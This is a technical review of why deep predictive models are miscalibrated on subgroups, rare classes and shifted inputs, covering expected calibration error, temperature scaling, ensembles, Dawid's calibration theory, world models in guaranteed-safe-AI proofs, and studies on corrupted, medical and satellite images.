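# Miscalibration of deep predictive models on subgroups, rare classes and shifted inputs

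## Calibration and its role in a safety guarantee

A predictive model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match the frequencies with which the predicted events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters have long used this idea, and machine learning researchers adopted it because neural networks also attach a probability to each prediction, and doctors, drivers and other software act on that number. A model can pass the usual calibration test on a large test set and still be far too confident about one group of patients, one rare kind of object or one kind of road. If a safety proof uses the model's probabilities as premises, errors in them can make its conclusion wrong.

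### Confidence, reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

An image classifier computes a score for each possible class of object. A function called the softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the prediction. That largest number is the model's confidence: the probability it gives to its own prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration as

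$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct the model is overconfident, and if 90 are correct it is underconfident.

Nobody can check this condition exactly, because a finite test set holds few predictions with the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.80 to 0.85, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large dip may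 reflect only a few cases.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins (often 15), $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%, and another holds the remaining 400, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 68%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038, or 3.8%. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.05.

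Guo and colleagues brought these tools to the attention of deep learning researchers. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the older design. They offered an explanation but did not claim it was causal. A network's training score improves as it gives higher probability to the right answers. Once it classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can improve the score further only by becoming more confident, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so.

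Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. With scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes, the confidence is 0.87; with $T = 2$ the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.67. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy do not change. The engineer chooses the $T$ that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, while a far more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out data and raised it to 25.49%. All the recalibration methods in the comparison assume, as Guo and colleagues stated, that the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

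Large networks can also be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. The older Vision Transformer had lower accuracy (81.8%) and a lower ECE (0.038). Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on its generation, but on familiar data temperature scaling, which fits a single number, still removes most of the miscalibration.

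*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also explains that the binned estimate of ECE tends to be too high and changes with the choice of bins. The upward bias comes from taking absolute values of noisy gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 25 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06. Anyone auditing a small group of patients should therefore expect a gap of roughly that size even if the model is well calibrated. Binning also biases the estimate downward, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel before the absolute value is taken.

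A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model is useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Dawid noted this case in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Current benchmarks have the same weakness. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) cites a recent result that a trivial predictor that always outputs the mean confidence can beat recalibration methods on standard calibration metrics.

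### What an average can hide

Suppose a model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8, but is right 90% of the time in one group and 70% of the time in another group of the same size. All the predictions fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.8 and the accuracy is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. The ECE is therefore zero and the reliability diagram's only point is on the diagonal, even though the confidence is off by 0.1 in each group.

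*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a more severe example. A calibrated cancer-risk model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a set of people, and 60% of them have cancer. Yet the set may consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do. The paper uses the term grouping loss for the loss from assigning the same probability to people whose true risks differ. It splits the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss from chance. If the two subgroups are the same size and everyone within a subgroup has the same risk, the Brier score is 0.24. Calibration loss is zero, chance accounts for 0.08, and grouping loss accounts for the other 0.16, which ECE cannot detect.

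In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) built the effect into synthetic data with known true probabilities. The data had 10,000 points in three clusters. The model's log-odds were too high by one in the first cluster, correct in the second and too low by one in the third. A predicted probability of 0.73 therefore corresponded to a true probability of 0.50, 0.73 or 0.88, depending on the cluster, and the unweighted average of these is 0.70. The reliability diagram for the whole data set looked close to perfect, while the diagrams for the separate clusters showed the errors.

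The usual recalibration methods help little here. For a yes-or-no prediction, temperature scaling and similar methods map each confidence value to a new one regardless of the input. Both groups with confidence 0.8 therefore receive the same new value, and raising it to 0.9 corrects the first group but doubles the calibration error in the second.

Even when no errors cancel, a group's miscalibration can have little effect on aggregate metrics because the group is small. If a group makes up 1% of the test data, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.55, its gap is a large 0.40, but it can add at most 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 to the ECE, and less if errors elsewhere in the bin offset it. The maximum calibration error can also barely change. If half of all test cases share the group's bin, the group is 2% of that bin and shifts its gap by 0.008. If the same model is then used where the group makes up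 30% of cases, the group contributes 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 to the average gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the model's behaviour on each kind of case is unchanged.

A good average can therefore cover for failures of different kinds, and they call for different checks.

Failures on subgroups are the most tractable because the affected cases are already in the test set. Comparing confidence with accuracy group by group will expose the problem, provided that the groups are large enough and someone thinks to check them. Conditional calibration means calibration within each regime, where a regime is a set of situations that can be identified before the outcome. Multicalibration extends this requirement to every group in a large collection of groups that may overlap.

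Confidence is defined only for the class the model predicts, so a low ECE can hide large errors on rare classes. For example, if 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour and a model gives every scan a tumour probability of 0.001, it predicts "healthy" each time with confidence 0.999 and is right 99% of the time, so its ECE is 0.009. A hospital that planned by these probabilities would expect one tumour but find ten. Perez-Lebel and colleagues distinguish top-label calibration, which considers only the predicted class, from the more demanding classwise calibration, which requires that among all inputs to which the model gives probability $s$ for a given class, a share $s$ belong to that class. A classwise check compares the predicted tumour probability of 0.001 with the actual frequency of 0.01 and reveals the tenfold error. This kind of error matters most for safety because accidents are also rare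 classes.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, is harder to guard against. Some of the shift may be a change in the mix of cases, as with the group that grew from 1% to 30%, and a group-by-group audit of the old data would have revealed that risk. But the relation between input and outcome can also change, or inputs can arrive that resemble nothing in the test set, and the old data can't reveal either problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, list shifts that occur in practice, including a new scanner, a different patient population, a change in how common a disease is, and a laboratory that stains its tissue samples differently. They note that for a long time most studies tested calibration methods only on data from the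 same distribution as the data used for fitting.

### Regimes and what is known beforehand

Evaluating a forecaster on subsets of the data can reveal errors that averages hide, but reporting the worst of all possible subsets is misleading, because some subsets make even the best forecaster look bad. Suppose someone forecasts a 50% chance of heads on each of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is the best possible forecast. If an evaluator looks only at the tosses that landed heads, the event forecast at 50% happened every time, and if the evaluator looks only at the tails, it never happened. The forecasts look wrong in both cases because the evaluator selected the tosses using information that nobody had before the coin landed.

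Dawid formalized the rule. A forecaster gives the probability of rain for each day one day ahead, and an evaluator picks a test set of days. The evaluator may use any criterion, as long as the choice to include a day depends only on what was known by the day before. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must then be certain that, over the selected days, the average forecast and the observed frequency of rain will converge, provided the evaluator selects infinitely many days. The theorem fails if the choice may depend on the outcome, because the evaluator could pick only dry days and make the observed frequency of rain zero.

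The rule permits many selections. In a climate where it rains on 30% of days overall, 60% of days after a wet day and about 17% of days after a dry one, a constant forecast of 30% is calibrated over the year. But an evaluator may select the days after rain, because yesterday's weather is known, and on those days the forecast is 30 percentage points too low. Dawid concluded more generally that correcting the overall calibration curve does not guarantee calibration on other permitted selections.

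Forecasters are nevertheless often judged by outcomes, especially after disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the trial of Italian seismologists for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, in which 309 people died. The paper also simulates 10,000 observations to compare the best possible forecaster with an "extremist" who adds a constant 2.5 to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of observations, however, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. If the public remembers only catastrophes, it will therefore reward forecasters who always predict one. As a remedy, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) proposes grouping forecasts by predicted value and averaging the outcomes within each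 group, which is what a reliability diagram does.

Machine learning researchers can make the same mistake. A researcher who collects a model's errors and reports its average confidence on them will always find overconfidence, because accuracy on those errors is zero by construction. Rare classes need particular care, because selecting examples by their true class means selecting them by outcome. Consider a better tumour model that gives a probability of 0.5 to ten scans, five of which show a tumour, and about 0.005 to the other 990, five of which also do. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet its average probability for the ten scans with tumours is about 0.25, which looks like a calibration failure if those scans are examined alone. The number of tumours a model catches is worth knowing, but it does not measure calibration. A fair test of calibration groups the scans by the tumour probability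 the model gave, or by facts available at the time, such as the patient's age or the make of the scanner.

What counts as known beforehand depends on who is forecasting and with what instruments. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, argued that the correct probabilities for a sequence of events vary with the information used to make the forecasts. A car with a rain sensor can treat wet roads as a regime. A car without any sign of rain cannot adjust its probabilities for wet roads, but an outside auditor with weather records can and should still check them there. A regime also does not need a name. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, and in the three-cluster experiment it recovered the true pattern of errors with a correlation of 0.95 without receiving the cluster labels. The method learns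 from past outcomes but places a new case by its input alone, so it uses only what is known before the new outcome.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems the kind of quantitative assurance that regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. Testing alone, they argue, cannot provide it, since testers may simply fail to find the dangerous case. Their Definition 3.1 calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

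- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.

Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative about them.

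Formally, a policy $\pi$ chooses actions based on past observations and actions, and a world model $m$ returns, for each state of the world and each action, one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The calculation depends on the real world only through $m$. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the figure it reports. This includes proofs that the probability is zero. They qualify such a proof as "relative to the world model", which is why the model's calibration matters.

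Suppose a delivery van's world model predicts a 0.001 chance of collision at each pedestrian crossing, the specification allows at most 0.002 at any crossing, and the verifier proves that the van's policy meets this limit. The true chance is 0.01 on wet nights, which account for 5% of crossings, and slightly over 0.0005 otherwise. The average is 0.001, which matches the prediction, so a test over all crossings finds the model calibrated. But on wet nights the risk is five times the limit. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this, because the verifier made no mistake and the error is in the world model.

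If the specification limits the average risk across crossings instead of the risk at every crossing, the guarantee holds as long as wet nights stay at 5% of the van's work. But if the company moves the van to evening deliveries in a rainy city and that share rises to 30%, the average risk becomes about 0.0034, which also exceeds the limit.

A safety guarantee can hold without calibration, as long as the world model does not give harm a lower probability than the frequency with which it occurs. A model that overstates the danger in every regime is badly calibrated but still usable in a safety proof, although the verifier will fail to certify some safe systems. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such caution by letting the world model return a set of distributions instead of a single one. The verifier must then establish the specification for every distribution in the set, and the bound holds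 in reality if the true distribution is among them. But an engineer who sizes the set by the average test error will make it too narrow to contain the truth on wet nights.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, uses the old engineering distinction between verification and validation. *Verification* means justifying that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). *Validation* means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society ("did I build the right system?"). The van passes verification against its world model, but people who cross the road on wet nights would say that it fails validation.

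The source of the world model therefore matters a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from a trained black-box simulator, near the bottom, through causal models that human experts have audited, up to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Engineers can write a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but this may be impossible for systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, in which case the model must be learned from data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that many machine learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". They hope to address this with Bayesian methods, which keep a distribution over possible world models and so in principle stay uncertain where data are thin. Exact Bayesian inference usually requires too much computation, so in practice how much of that uncertainty is preserved depends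 on the quality of the approximation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them where others can inspect them. This is a fair response to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any model to support a guarantee, as far as comparison with other approaches goes, but it leaves open whether a learned model's probabilities are good enough in the regimes that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues also observe that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create situations without precedent, and they advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur.

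## Image classifiers on corrupted images and at new sites

Developers who expect distribution shift need to know how well calibrated a model will remain. Image classifiers are a good place to start because researchers can easily make shifted test sets by blurring labelled photographs or adding noise to them. Later studies instead used real images from different scanners, hospitals and countries.

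### Corrupting the test images step by step

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities each. The correct labels stay the same, so accuracy should fall as the corruption grows, and ideally a network's confidence would fall with it.

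The researchers compared a plain network with several methods that aim at better probabilities. For temperature scaling, they used a held-out set of undamaged images. For dropout, they ran each image through the network 128 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and averaged the predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and the researchers used ten.

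Averaging the networks' probabilities lowers confidence where the networks disagree. Suppose five networks classify photographs as trucks or buses, and each always assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class it predicts. On a clear photograph, all five predict "truck", and the ensemble's confidence is 0.95. On a blurred photograph, three predict "truck" and two predict "bus", so the average probability of a truck falls to (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.59. But if the blur causes all five networks to make the same error, the ensemble's confidence stays at 0.95.

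The table shows each method's ECE across the 80 corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the median ECE by about 30% and the ensemble cut it by about 70%. The methods had similarly low errors under light damage. As the damage increased, their errors differed more, and calibration got worse with every method. Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do well only because ten networks have more parameters than one. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage, so size alone does not explain the effect.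 Five networks gave most of the gain.

The ranking did not hold for every kind of data. For a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, the researchers simulated shift by replacing categories at random. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and an ensemble had a median of 0.100. On handwritten digits that they rotated or moved sideways, an approximate Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference did best, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet. That difficulty is a reason to doubt that Bayesian methods will keep a large model uncertain where data are thin. When the researchers gave the digit classifiers pictures of letters, most methods still produced high confidence, although no answer could be right.

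### Newer architectures

The image networks in that comparison were ResNets, a convolutional design that processes an image by sliding small filters across it. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) examined whether newer models behave the same way. They measured 180 models from 16 families, including Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with an architecture first developed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which also uses no convolutions. Both families combined high accuracy with good calibration on clean ImageNet photographs, and their ECE rose more slowly than that of other families as corruption increased. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated under heavy corruption.

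Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data, but they mostly compared correction methods applied to the same network. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that results on familiar data carried over better. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was true on newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images. They concluded that for some recent model families, calibration worsens so slowly under shift that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

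Minderer and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families by pretraining, the initial training on a large general dataset before training for a specific task. ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 on clean images after temperature scaling. They suspected that architecture was the main cause. However, binned estimates of ECE are noisy, so a pretraining effect of a few thousandths would be hard to detect. The noise is smaller for more accurate models, and they warned that the choice of bin number can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and ECE. Their conclusions about the families were the same when they used the Brier score, which needs no bins.

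Hekler and colleagues found that newer models such as ConvNeXt, which were underconfident on clean images, were better calibrated on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs for the same classes. The ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the newer models' underconfidence.

Recalibration on clean images can undo this cancellation. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean images, and 70% for both on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling raises the confidence on clean images to 86%, which matches the accuracy, but it also raises the confidence on corrupted images, perhaps to 80%, and makes the model overconfident there. Hekler and colleagues measured such an effect in a model called EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth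 of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

### Changes of scanner, hospital and place

Findings on artificially corrupted images do not always hold for real shifts, so Roschewitz and colleagues assembled eight tasks in which the test images differ from the training images in ways that occur in practice.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
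| Objects and living things (Entity30) | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals, with different staining |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One US hospital system | Another US hospital system |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | United States | France and India |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner model | Five other scanners, and a second image type from the first |
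| Animals in wildlife cameras | 182 | One set of locations | Other locations |
| Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

For each task they trained six architectures from random starting weights. They also fine-tuned four foundation models, large models that other researchers had pretrained on broad collections of images, and a fifth, biomedical one for the four medical tasks. With five training methods, this produced 420 models, 240 trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned.

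The standard training method, cross-entropy, rewards a model for giving the correct class a high probability. The alternatives are meant to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class, in this study from 100% to 97.5% when there are two classes. Entropy regularisation rewards spreading probability over several classes, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies with high probability. The fifth method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Without recalibration, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of standard training. After recalibration, none of the alternatives was consistently better than cross-entropy, so engineers who plan to recalibrate can keep the standard method.

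The ten recalibration methods ranged from temperature scaling to techniques that compute a separate temperature for each image. For single models, the choice of method mattered less than whether the recalibration set included unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a surface texture for every ten ordinary images. No class is correct for a texture, so they gave every class the same target probability (1/2 in the X-ray task, 1/17 in Living17) and fitted the temperature on the mixture. The methods that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shift. An add-on that adjusts the temperature by an image's distance from familiar images improved calibration on mammograms, made little difference on several tasks and worsened it with some methods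 on tissue slides.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images and with every recalibration method tested. The researchers also compared the same architecture with and without pretraining, and attributed the gain to pretraining rather than size. This is compatible with the earlier result of Minderer and colleagues, who compared different amounts of pretraining on clean images but not pretraining with none. Ensembles of three models reduced calibration error further. The best results overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each and averaging their predictions.

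### Why a correction fitted on clean images misses the shift

Temperature scaling can do little under a severe shift, as tests on satellite images show. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, for four collections of aerial and satellite scenes. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images and then added synthetic clouds at five levels, covering from about 20% of the pixels to all of them.

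On clear images, the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite-pretrained group and 0.038 for the general-purpose group. At the third cloud level, the average accuracy of all 16 classifiers fell from 0.84 to 0.34, while their confidence fell much less. The satellite-pretrained group then had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, and the general-purpose group had 0.241 before and 0.251 after. A classifier that is right on 34% of images and overconfident by 0.40 has an average confidence of about 0.74.

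The same explanation applies to shifts other than cloud cover. Two agencies could have the same classifier and the same 400 clear images, but later receive different images to classify, one clear and the other cloudy. Both would compute the same temperature, because the calculation uses only the 400 images, but the second agency would need a much higher one. A larger set of clear images would not help, since it would only determine the same temperature more precisely.

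Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derived the exact condition under which calibration does carry over. They assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Let $S$ be the model's confidence and $r(X)$ the true probability that its prediction for input $X$ is correct. Predictions with confidence $s$ are then equally accurate in the old and new data if and only if

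$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,r(X) \mid S = s\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,r(X) \mid S = s\,].$$

For example, suppose that half of the images with confidence 0.8 are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct prediction, and half are hard, with a 65% chance. Average accuracy is 80%, so the model is calibrated at that confidence level. If 20% of a new site's images at that confidence are easy and 80% are hard, accuracy drops to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%, and the model is overconfident. A site's images could also be very different without harming calibration, as long as the average chance of a correct prediction at each confidence level stayed the same, but nobody can confirm that from clean data alone.

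Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet on two collections of handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its ECE was 68.2% without correction and 68.1% with temperature scaling. Their own method, which uses unlabelled house-number photographs during training, reduced it to 36.8%. Calibration with labelled house-number photographs reduced it to 0.5%, though a network can have a low ECE and still misread many house numbers.

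A temperature fitted on familiar data can also adjust confidence in the wrong direction for new data. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect two conditions in chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. Both networks were underconfident on the validation images from the first system, so the fitted temperatures were below one, between 0.75 and 0.82, and raised confidence. At the new site, ECE changed by at most 0.006 in any of the four combinations of network and condition. In one it was 0.181 both before and after the correction. Average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. Zhang and colleagues regard this rise as the main safety concern, but any temperature below one would cause it, because it makes every prediction more confident, right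 or wrong. The nearly unchanged ECE is stronger evidence that the correction helped little at the new site. The temperatures are also uncertain, because the validation set had only 202 images.

### The cost on familiar images

The texture images in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues carry no information about a new scanner either, so they must help in another way. Their target gives every class the same probability, so adding them raises the fitted temperature, which evens out the predicted probabilities and lowers confidence on every image. This improves calibration at a new hospital, where the model would have been overconfident, but makes the model underconfident at the old hospital, where the original temperature was about right. Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off between calibration on familiar and shifted images on five of their eight tasks.

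An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower wherever they disagree about the answer. Because an ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members, averaging well-calibrated networks tends to make it somewhat underconfident on familiar images. This probably explains why adding textures helped single models but not ensembles, since textures also lower confidence and the two effects together can lower it too far. For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on shifted images and worsened it even more on familiar ones.

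Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than applying it to the finished ensemble, but in five tasks the opposite was true on familiar images. Fitting the temperature after averaging corrects the ensemble's underconfidence on familiar images, but that underconfidence would have helped at a new site.

Lehmann and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when they replaced their simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that keeps a distribution over possible classifiers. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how often heavy cloud occurs. If the simple classifier has an ECE of 0.50 under heavy cloud and the Gaussian process 0.25, the switch reduces the average ECE only if more than about 22% of the images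 are heavily clouded. An operator may still prefer the Gaussian process at a lower share if a confident mistake does much more harm than an unnecessary manual check.

Ensembles were less effective on the satellite images than in the earlier studies. They reduced the error somewhat at the third cloud level but increased it at full cloud cover for one encoder, Prithvi. One likely reason is that the five members shared an unchanged encoder and differed only in the small classifier on top. If the encoder loses the relevant details of a cloudy scene, all five classifiers receive the same poor input and will tend to make similar predictions. Ovadia and colleagues had trained ten complete networks, which takes far more computation.

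### How far scale and pretraining help

Minderer and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues provide good evidence of some improvement in calibration, covering hundreds of models and, in the later study, real changes of equipment and population. One could conclude that the problem is shrinking by itself as models become larger and pretraining becomes routine. For an engineer who can do either, fine-tuning a foundation model is normally a better choice than training from scratch.

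The improvement is less dependable in specialised fields. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found that some of the best-calibrated models on ImageNet had no convolutions. In the satellite study, pretraining on satellite images did not improve accuracy under shift, and the satellite-pretrained group had the higher ECE of the two groups at every level of cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six models for classifying brain tumours in MRI scans, and the medical foundation model that did best on validation data generalised worst to external images.

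Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the satellite result. Clouds, noise and blur changed the output of the satellite-pretrained encoders less than that of the general-purpose encoders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between outputs for clean and corrupted images was about 0.82 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. An encoder that has learned to ignore such disturbances may give the classifier almost the same numbers for a cloudy scene as for a clear one, so the classifier stays confident. The evidence is correlational, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size. One encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its output also hardly changed.

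Calibration on clear images was a poor guide to which satellite classifier would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clear images and ECE at the third cloud level was only 0.07 (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). Minderer and colleagues had found much more agreement, but their models differed widely in quality. The satellite encoders differed little on clear images, so there was not much of a ranking to preserve.

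The remaining errors also weaken a common safeguard, which is to send the least confident 10% of predictions to a person. On clear satellite images this removed a useful share of the mistakes, but the gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe, because many of the wrong predictions were confident. An operator can at least see heavy cloud in the image, so a separate cloud detector could withhold the classifier's answers. A new patient population or a change in how a laboratory prepares its slides may be much harder to notice.

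Papers on image models seldom report calibration. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite foundation models and found none that reported a calibration metric for model predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviewed 705 studies and could confirm testing on independent external data in 173 of them. Only ten reported any evidence about calibration or uncertainty.

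## Rare classes and unseen subtypes

A classifier can be badly calibrated even on clear images from a familiar source if its training data held few or no examples of the class or subtype shown. Most large image collections are long-tailed, meaning that a few classes supply most of the images and many others supply only a handful each.

### How scarce examples get inflated scores

In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), Lyu, Zhou and Zhong examined the effect of scarcity in a simple case, a linear classifier with two classes. Their theory also applies to the last layer of an image network, which is usually a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It predicts the rare class if the total is positive and the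 common class if it is negative. An example's margin is the size of this total, counted as negative if the prediction is wrong.

In the theory, the features of each class scatter in a bell-shaped cloud around the class average, and the two clouds overlap. If there are enough features per training example, a classifier can still separate the training examples perfectly, because it can use accidental peculiarities of individual examples. Lyu and colleagues study the classifier that makes the smallest training margin, $\kappa$, as large as possible. Up to scale, ordinary training by gradient descent approaches the same classifier when the data are separable. On new examples the margins are then approximately

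$$a - b + G \;\text{ (rare class)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + b + G \;\text{ (common class)},$$

where $a$ measures how well the classifier separates the class averages, $b$ is how far its boundary has moved towards the rare class, and $G$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On training examples the margin is $\kappa$ or the value above, whichever is larger. Training thus lifts every margin that would have been below $\kappa$ up to $\kappa$.

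The ratio of features to training examples limits the average squared lift over the whole training set. Rare examples count for little in that average, so the classifier can lift them a long way at small cost, and it moves its boundary towards them. In one simulation, Lyu and colleagues used 10,000 examples with 4,000 features, and 15% of the examples belonged to the rare class. Their equations give roughly these values for that setting:

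| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin on new examples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Average lift during training | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Share of training examples lifted | 61% | 18% |
| Errors on training examples | 0% | 0% |
| Errors on new examples | 25% | 3% |

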